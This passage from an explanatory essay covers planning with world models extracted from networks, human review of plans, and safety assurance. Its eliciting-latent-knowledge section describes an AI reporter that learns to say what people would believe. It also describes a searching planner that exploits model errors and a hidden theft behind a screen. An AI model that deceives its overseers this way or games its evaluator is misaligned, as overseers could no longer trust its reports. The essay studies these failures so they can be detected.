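Errors in predicting the forbidden effects do similar damage. Suppose 2% of 10,000 plans are safe, and the model passes all the safe plans and 1% of the dangerous ones. Then 200 safe plans and 98 dangerous ones survive. About a third of the surviving plans are dangerous, even though the check is 99% accurate. If the dangerous plans also reach the outcome faster, they will take most of the top places in the list.

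### Remedies and their costs

An easy first check is to rescore the winning plan with a model that wasn't used in the search. In the example with 100 worthless plans, the new score would average 0, and the drop from 2.5 would reveal the error. But if people keep searching until a plan passes both models, they will find plans that exploit errors in both.

Another option is to score the plans with several models from the start and average their estimates. Averaging four estimates with independent errors halves the standard deviation, so the best of the 100 worthless plans would score about 1.25. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it would still score about 2.0, and adding more models would never bring it below about 1.8. Networks trained on the same operators' logbook would all make the same error about the gate. Extracting models from networks with different designs and training data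 is therefore better, though it takes more work than training the same network again.

An uncertainty penalty subtracts a multiple of the models' disagreement from each plan's predicted value. With a multiplier of 1, a plan with a predicted value of 5 and a disagreement of 3 scores 2, while a plan with a predicted value of 4 and a disagreement of 0.5 scores 3.5, so the planner picks the second. The penalty rejects some good plans only because they are unfamiliar. The models can also agree on a wrong forecast, as the forgotten obstacles show.

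The search can also stay close to situations in the records, for example by limiting the Mahalanobis distance used earlier to check edited states, but a strict limit allows only small variations on current practice. In the original reservoir, the limit could exclude opening the gate to 3 on a dry day, which may be the new idea the search was meant to find.

The last remedy is to carry out a plan in small steps, compare each result with the forecast, and search again from the new state. Mistakes then do less damage, provided the early steps are reversible and reveal the error. This may take a long time. In the earlier gate trials, the engineers would need 400 days at each setting to measure an effect of 0.2 metres with a standard error of 0.1 metres, unless they could measure the rain and allow for it. Some actions, such as breaching a dam, cannot be done in small steps.

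### Can the model tell the plans apart?

A search can't tell a bad plan from a good one if the model predicts the same future for both. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability*, call this counterfactual collapse. It happens easily when a plan's consequences are out of sight. For example, a robot's push may leave the image unchanged but determine whether an object behind a screen can still be reached.

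They measure it with a score called counterfactual separability:

1. From one history, roll the model out under two different action sequences.
2. Measure the distance between the two imagined futures in the latent space.
3. Find out from the simulator whether the two sequences really lead to different outcomes.
4. Repeat for many pairs, and compute how often a pair with different outcomes lies further apart than a pair with the same outcome.

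A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The earlier reservoir program that ignored the gate would score 0.5 for gate settings on any one day, because it gives every setting the same forecast.

Zhou and Zhang compared five existing kinds of world model with one of their own, which they trained to keep apart futures that look alike but have different outcomes. They used a task with a partly hidden object and a maze of identical corridors, with five random seeds for each model:

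| Model | Separability, hidden object | Success | Separability, maze | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to reconstruct observations | 0.61 | 47.8% | 0.58 | 52.4% |
| With reward and value added | 0.66 | 55.6% | 0.63 | 58.1% |
| With generic contrastive training | 0.70 | 58.4% | 0.68 | 61.5% |
| Dreamer type | 0.69 | 62.9% | 0.67 | 65.7% |
| TD-MPC type | 0.71 | 65.1% | 0.70 | 67.3% |
| Zhou and Zhang's model | 0.84 | 74.6% | 0.86 | 78.9% |

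Across the five existing models, separability and success had a correlation of 0.94 on the first task and 0.95 on the second. Zhou and Zhang rightly leave out their own model, since they trained it for separability. But with only five points, a correlation of 0.94 is compatible, by the usual approximation, with a true value anywhere from about 0.3 to nearly 1. The models also differ in many other ways, any of which could improve separability and planning together.

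In a simulated kitchen, Zhou and Zhang measured the share of failures in which the planner had chosen a sequence with a high predicted value but a low real one. It fell from 18.4% with the best existing model to 9.7% with theirs, so better separation seems to leave fewer errors for the search to exploit. Most of the gain depended on training with pairs that look alike. Without these pairs, success on the hidden object fell to 67.5%, close to the best existing model's rate. However, their model used the simulator's outcome labels in training, which the other models did not have. Zhou and Zhang acknowledge that they still need to compare it with a model that gets the same labels.

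Separability also does not show which outcome is better. The network trained on the operators' logbook gives different forecasts for an open and a nearly closed gate, so it could score perfectly even though it has the effect backwards. The score is useful to compute before a search because a low value is a good reason not to start, but the direction and size of each effect still need checking when the value is high.

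### Comparing plans in the same situation

Forecasting each plan separately mixes its effect with luck. If one plan's rollouts happen to get more rain, that plan will look worse than it is. In *WhatIf*, Yang, Sun and Zhao (2026) propose a world model for robots that runs all candidate plans through the same situation, with the same hidden masses and friction and the same random disturbances.

Testing two plans in the same situations can greatly reduce the number of rollouts needed to compare them. If each plan's results have a variance of 1 and the two sets of results have a correlation of ρ across situations, the difference between them has a variance of 2(1 − ρ) per shared situation, compared with 2 for separate ones. With ρ = 0.9, shared situations require a tenth as many rollouts to rank the plans as reliably. Errors that affect both plans equally, such as a forecast that overstates rainfall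 by half a metre, also cancel.

The model is designed to infer the hidden situation from what the robot has seen. For each candidate action it then builds a new causal graph of which objects touch and push which others. A push that never reaches the blue block leaves the blue block's forecast unchanged. The planner starts from a current plan and switches to another only if the new plan

- has a higher average result over the shared situations, after a penalty for disagreement between models, and
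- does worse than the current plan by more than a set margin in at most an agreed share of those situations.

The second condition bounds the probability of harm, which can't be calculated from average results. Suppose the current plan works 50% of the time and a new one 60%. If the new plan works in every situation where the old one does, switching never hurts. If it fails in as many of those situations as possible, switching turns success into failure 40% of the time. Yang and colleagues prove that recorded data alone can't distinguish such cases, for the same reason such data couldn't distinguish the two machines with a loose wire and a hidden switch. In their model, the design determines which case holds, so the bound on harm is only as reliable as the design.

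Harm here also means doing worse than the current plan. If the current plan floods the town, another plan that floods it equally badly counts as harmless. The search therefore still needs separate conditions to rule out the forbidden effects.

*WhatIf* gives proofs and a detailed experimental design but no experimental results, so it is not yet known whether the method works on a robot. It also relies on Kori and Russo's conditions for reading a forecast as the effect of an action, and the operators' logbook does not meet those conditions.

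Both of these 2026 models were designed for planning from the start. Zhou and Zhang trained theirs from scratch and have not tried their score on large pretrained networks. No published work seems to extract a causal model from an already trained network and then search it for plans, though such work may exist. The obstacle experiment comes close, since it checked imagined states for a forbidden effect. But its probe was part of the training, and the planner searched using the network's own transition function rather than an explicit model extracted from it.

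## Letting people check the model and the plan

The search over the two reservoirs returned three routes, and someone who knows the river still has to choose among them. That person must be able to see which variables and causal links each route depends on, ask what happens if one link is wrong, compare the routes with each other and with doing nothing, and reject all of them.

Asking about wrong links matters most, because a search tends to pick routes that exploit the model's errors. Suppose the engineers doubt two links. The upper gate might release 10% less water than its setting indicates. And if the lower reservoir is smaller than the surveyors thought, each metre released from the upper one would raise it by more than a metre. Rerunning the equations gives:

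| Upper gate | Lower gate | Chance of success | Chance if the upper gate releases 10% less | Extra rise per metre before the lower reservoir passes 8 metres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 51% | 0% | None |
| 2, 2, 2 | 1, 2, 1 | 90% | 51% | None |
| 3, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2 | 99% | 90% | 14% |

The first two routes fill the lower reservoir to exactly 8 metres, so even a slight underestimate would put it over the limit. The third sends the most water past the town but is the only one with room for error, which the original scores did not show.

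The model can also have a link in the wrong direction, as in the operators' logbook, or a link where none exists. The engineers should therefore be able to reverse or remove a link as well as change its size.

### An interface, screen by screen

Parts of an interface for this exist, but there seems to be no published system that joins them for a model extracted from a network. It could have six screens:

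1. **The question.** The engineer states the outcome, the forbidden effects and the permitted interventions, using a list of extracted variables. Next to each variable are a definition, the probe's typical error and a few recorded days when the value was high or low. Planning software already accepts goals and limits like these, but for variables that people defined themselves.
2. **The routes.** The screen compares the routes with normal operation under the same weather. It gives each one's chance of success, its worst value for every forbidden effect and its first irreversible step. Ordinary software can do this once the model is a program.
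3. **The chain behind a route.** A graph shows only the links that the route uses, each with its source and the conditions that the records cover. Viewers for attribution graphs exist for language models, though the graphs are slow to read.
4. **A wrong link.** The engineer weakens, removes or reverses a link, and the program rescores every route. It lists first the links where the smallest error would make the route fail. For a written-out model this is ordinary sensitivity analysis. For parts still inside a network, WorldModelLens offers edited replays, which are still largely untested.
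5. **A past case.** The engineer picks a day they remember, compares the model's replay with the record, and asks what another gate setting would have done. Research code can do the replay, but checking the counterfactual answer usually requires a simulator.
6. **The decision.** The engineer can approve the first step, refuse everything, or return a route with an objection such as "never open both gates at night". The objection becomes a new condition for the search. Approval software is common, but this conversion works only if the model has variables for the objection.

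Refusing a route should take no more effort than approving it, and after a refusal the gates should keep following their usual rules. Otherwise, a tired operator may approve a route just to clear the screen.

Every screen depends on labels such as "level of the upper reservoir". If a label is wrong, people can check a plan carefully and still approve something they would have refused if the label had been right.

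### A translator that reports what people would believe

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes how a translator from a network's variables into words could pass every test people can set and still mislead them. The example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor takes a camera's view and a planned sequence of actions, and outputs the video the camera will record. A search then picks actions whose predicted videos look good to people.

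Some action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. Such a sequence might let a thief take the diamond and put a screen showing a picture of it in front of the camera. The video would look fine, but to forecast it, the predictor would probably have to represent the theft, or at least the screen, somewhere in its activations.

An obvious remedy is a reporter, a second output head that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People would train it on cases simple enough for them to know the answer. But two very different reporters would do equally well:

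- The direct translator finds the predictor's variables for the diamond and puts their values into words.
- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer.

The direct translator and the human simulator agree whenever people are right. When the screen hides the theft, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". If people mislabel ten of 1,000 training cases, the human simulator can match all 1,000 labels while the direct translator matches 990, so training favours the wrong reporter.

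Direct translation is easy when the model's variables match human concepts. If the model stores what is at each point in space, a reporter only has to search those points for a diamond. In an ontology mismatch, the variables don't correspond to the concepts people use. A model might represent only atoms, or forecast social trends without a variable for any individual's beliefs. Christiano and colleagues worry most about variables that are neither finer nor coarser versions of human concepts. The harder the translation is to learn, the more likely training is to produce the human simulator.

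Probes can fail in the same way. A probe trained on a simulator's true state avoids the problem inside that simulator, but for a real reservoir the labels come from a gauge or the operators' notes. If the gauge sometimes sticks, a probe that predicts the gauge reading will fit the labels better than one that predicts the true water level. Comparing the probe's output with an independent measurement of the level on days when the gauge was stuck would show which of the two it predicts.

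### Remedies and counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues want a method that works whatever the network has learned, so they reject a proposal if they can describe a plausible case in which it fails. They first try to improve the training data.

A person could operate the vault, try to fool an observer and then label what really happened. These labels would penalise a reporter that copies the observer. But a better reporter of the same kind could check for every trick a person might think of. It would match all the labels and still miss an attack based on physics that nobody understands.

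AI assistants could therefore help people learn more about the world before labelling. But training a network to predict how proteins fold, for example, may take far less computation than training one that can also explain the folding. People would then always understand less than the predictor they were trying to check.

Imitative generalisation would search for the change to people's own model of the world that most improves their predictions. In the worst case, the best model has no variable for "diamond" or "robber", and people can use it only to label the video.

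They then consider penalties that might make training prefer the direct translator:

| What training penalises | Why this might help | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | The human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning | If the predictor is large enough, translation is even more complex |
| Computation time | The direct translator can reuse what the predictor has worked out | Simulating people may be cheap on the training cases |
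| Waiting for late results | The predictor works out the theft before it works out the final video | It may establish early that nobody would notice a theft, and the reporter stops there |
| Working with many predictors | The direct translator fits one predictor's variables, while the human simulator needs only the video | The human simulator can check which predictor it is attached to and give nonsense for all others |
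| Inconsistent answers | The human simulator may report tampering in one case and miss it in a nearly identical one | A reporter can learn to look consistent to people |

The counterexamples to the penalties on computation and inconsistency are the least certain. Someone may find training cases in which simulating people takes more work than translating. A method that fails in the worst case can also still be useful, and a real project could combine several methods. In 2021 Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that a worst-case solution is possible. No such solution seems to have appeared since.

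### Results since 2021

One line of research looks for knowledge in a language model without using human labels. The method in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) turns each question into two statements, one answering yes and one answering no. A probe gives them probabilities p and q of being true, and training minimises

(p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)²

The first term requires the two probabilities to sum to 1, and the second penalises a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

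The objective doesn't test for truth, so a probe that detects whether a typical person would say yes can score as well as one that detects truth. In 2023 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues demonstrated this problem by adding irrelevant words to the statements at random. The method often learned to tell those words apart instead of finding the answers.

The experiments in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) are more encouraging. They used models trained to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" appeared instead. Probes trained only on Alice's easy questions still recovered much of the truth on Bob's hard ones. The best method closed about 75% of the gap between untruthful and truthful contexts.

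This is close to what a checker needs, since people can label easy cases and want help with hard ones. But the errors were artificial and the questions used concepts that people already share with the model, so the result is weak evidence about ontology mismatch.

Another approach has a second language model describe the first one's activations in words, which would be convenient for an interface. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the descriptions contain anything beyond the input text, using questions such as which currency a country uses. A method called LIT, which trains the second model to answer questions about activations, averaged 0.64 with Llama 3.1. The same language model also averaged 0.64 when given only the text and the question. With Ministral, LIT scored 0.61 and the text alone scored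 0.68.

Li and colleagues also gave the studied network and the translator different knowledge, and the translator's descriptions often contained what the translator itself knew. A translator can therefore replace the network's beliefs with its own, as well as with a person's. A good control is to teach the network a false fact that the translator doesn't know, then check whether the translator reports that fact or its own belief.

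*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead changes the training by telling a language model how strong the oversight is in each case, in the hope that in deployment the model will answer as it would for an ideal evaluator. No evaluator in training is ideal, so the approach again depends on how the model generalises from cases people can judge.

### What people have learned from models

The best evidence that people can learn from a network's internals comes from chess. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero that top players might not know:

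1. They took positions where AlphaZero's search clearly preferred one line of play, and found a sparse direction in its activations that scored this line above a worse one.
2. They kept a direction if a weaker, earlier version of AlphaZero could learn from example positions to choose the stronger version's moves.
3. They kept it only if it fitted the activations from AlphaZero's own games better than those from human games.
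4. Four grandmasters solved positions for three or four concepts each, studied AlphaZero's moves in further examples, and then solved new positions.

All four players improved, by 6 to 42 percentage points. Each player saw only 12 or 16 positions per test, so the gains ranged from one position to five. Luck alone is unlikely to explain this, because if players had a one-in-three chance of solving each position in both tests, all four would improve only about 3% of the time. But no control group studied AlphaZero's moves in positions chosen without the concepts, so the players may simply have warmed up or got used to its style.

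The grandmasters never saw the directions or a causal graph. They learned from examples, which suits a player who has to recognise good moves, but an engineer checking a plan also has to explain why a causal link should hold. The four grandmasters were also among the world's best players, so their results are a poor guide to how quickly an ordinary operator would learn.

Scientists can use experiments to test what they learn from a model. Felix Wong and colleagues (2023) trained networks to predict which molecules kill bacteria, then searched each promising molecule for a smaller part that the networks scored highly by itself. They tested 283 compounds from about 12 million candidates and found a new structural class of antibiotics, one member of which reduced drug-resistant infections in mice. The experiments confirmed the prediction, but the researchers explained it by varying the networks'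 input, not by reading their internal states.

A more recent case did involve a model's internals. In January 2026 the companies Goodfire and Prima Mente reported that a model of DNA fragments in blood relied partly on the fragments' lengths to detect Alzheimer's disease. A simple classifier built on this finding also worked on a separate group of patients. That is a useful check, but it is not a laboratory experiment and doesn't show whether the fragments play any part in causing the disease. In both cases people extracted a predictor, which isn't enough to plan a treatment.

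### Do explanations improve decisions?

People can find an explanation convincing without making better decisions. In a 2023 study, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 clinicians written cases and X-rays of patients with breathing failure. Without AI, they diagnosed 73% of cases correctly. An accurate AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with an explanation that highlighted parts of the X-ray. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with an explanation. So the explanations did little to protect the clinicians from a bad model.

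Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. People's decisions were no more accurate than when they saw only the AI's confidence. In a review of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, and that explanations made no significant difference.

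Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found a case where explanations did help. When people had to choose a way through a difficult maze, highlighting a route reduced their reliance on wrong answers, because checking the route was much easier than solving the maze. This suggests that the screen behind each route should show evidence people can check quickly. For example, "Opening gate 4 lowers the town's water" is hard to judge, but people can check three recorded days when gate 4 opened in dry weather in a minute.

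Asking people for their own answer first can also help. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that designs of this kind reduced over-reliance, but that participants disliked the most effective ones. Designers who choose an interface by user satisfaction could therefore pick one that encourages people to approve bad plans.

### Finding and fixing errors

Barez, in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, a research agenda from Oxford in 2026, proposes to judge an explanation by whether an expert can use it to find a mistake. A doctor would ask why a model advised against surgery, and software would do the following:

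1. Generate competing hypotheses, such as "the patient's age lowered the score" and "age raised a general estimate of risk".
2. Find the components involved and test them on cases that separate the hypotheses, such as a young patient with many risk factors.
3. Explain the result in medical terms.
4. If the doctor objects, try several edits, estimate their side effects and apply the best one permanently.
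5. Test whether the edit worked, whether other abilities suffered, and whether the fault returned in another form, such as date of birth in place of age.

Barez's main measure is the error detection rate, the share of planted errors that experts catch. Barez compares the rate when experts have the explanation with the rate when they have a different explanation or none. Barez also measures speed and false alarms, since a frightening explanation can make people reject everything. Suppose 10 of 100 recommendations are wrong. An explanation that raises the number of errors caught from five to eight may do more harm than good if it also raises the number of good recommendations rejected from five to 30.

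These tests are better than asking whether an explanation looks right, and they would work for plans too. For example, researchers could deliberately reverse an arrow in the reservoir graph and count how many engineers reject the routes that depend on it.

The agenda is a proposal with no results yet, and part of it looks circular. To remove the influence of a patient's hair colour, the software would adjust the medical model until a second network, which reads the model's activations, indicates that hair colour has no influence. It would then use the same network to check whether the edit worked. Li and colleagues found this type of network unreliable, so the tests on actual patients' cases are the important ones.

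Permanent edits also make an expert's mistakes permanent. In one of the agenda's examples, a patient has a cough and shortness of breath after a long flight. The model suggests a lung infection, and according to the explanation, its mistake was overlooking jet lag. But these symptoms can be signs of a blood clot in the lungs, so a correction towards jet lag would make the model more dangerous for later patients. It would be safer to have a second expert review each correction before applying it, and to keep the old version of the model.

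### Evidence that a model is safe to use

An engineer who approves one route also relies on the model being fit for purpose. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, explains why good forecasts aren't enough to assure a vehicle's safety. A model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but engineers also have to know how the risk changes when visibility itself deteriorates, which assumptions the tests relied on, and whether those assumptions still hold on the road.

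*Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2026) proposes writing the conditions for safe operation as a structural causal model that a machine can check. The model combines fixed constraints, probabilities and causal links, and covers the system's own condition and its surroundings. The paper illustrates the method by analysing hazards and deriving safety requirements for autonomous driving.

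This differs from extraction because people write the model to state what safe operation requires, regardless of what a network has learned. A system could use both. For the reservoirs, the safety model might require a working gauge and an inflow below 4 metres, and the interface would withdraw every route if either condition failed. Comparing the safety model with the extracted one could also reveal hazards missing from either.

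An automatic check can follow the human one. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) recommends that a world model pass its forecasts, uncertainties and unresolved assumptions to a separate safety filter, which accepts, changes or rejects each action. The filter has its own assumptions, so people have to check those too.

No existing benchmark can replace this work. *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford policy brief, concludes that none gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging a world model for safety-critical use. Older video benchmarks measure picture quality and smoothness. Newer ones test physical common sense or usefulness to robots, but a model can score well and still represent physics poorly. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey, concludes that predictive accuracy alone can't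 establish safety, because errors can also enter through memory, planning, control and later updates.

Zhang and colleagues warn in particular against using one model to both train and test a system. If the model underestimates skidding in the rain, a car trained in it will learn to drive too fast and then pass its test. The same would happen to engineers who searched an extracted model for a route and used that model to approve it. The brief recommends continued field testing, by evaluators who also choose the test conditions. That would make the people who set the reservoir trials independent of those who extracted the model. (One of the brief's authors, Fei-Fei Li, runs a company that builds world models, but this recommendation would make such models harder to sell.)

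*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* calls for still stronger evidence in its scale of world models. One of the higher levels requires formal proof that the model is a sound simplification of physical laws. The level below requires causal models that human experts have fully audited. An extracted model of two reservoirs could perhaps reach that lower level, because an expert can check each of its few links against measurements. A model with thousands of links would take experts far longer to check, and they would have to decide which links they could safely leave unchecked for a given plan.
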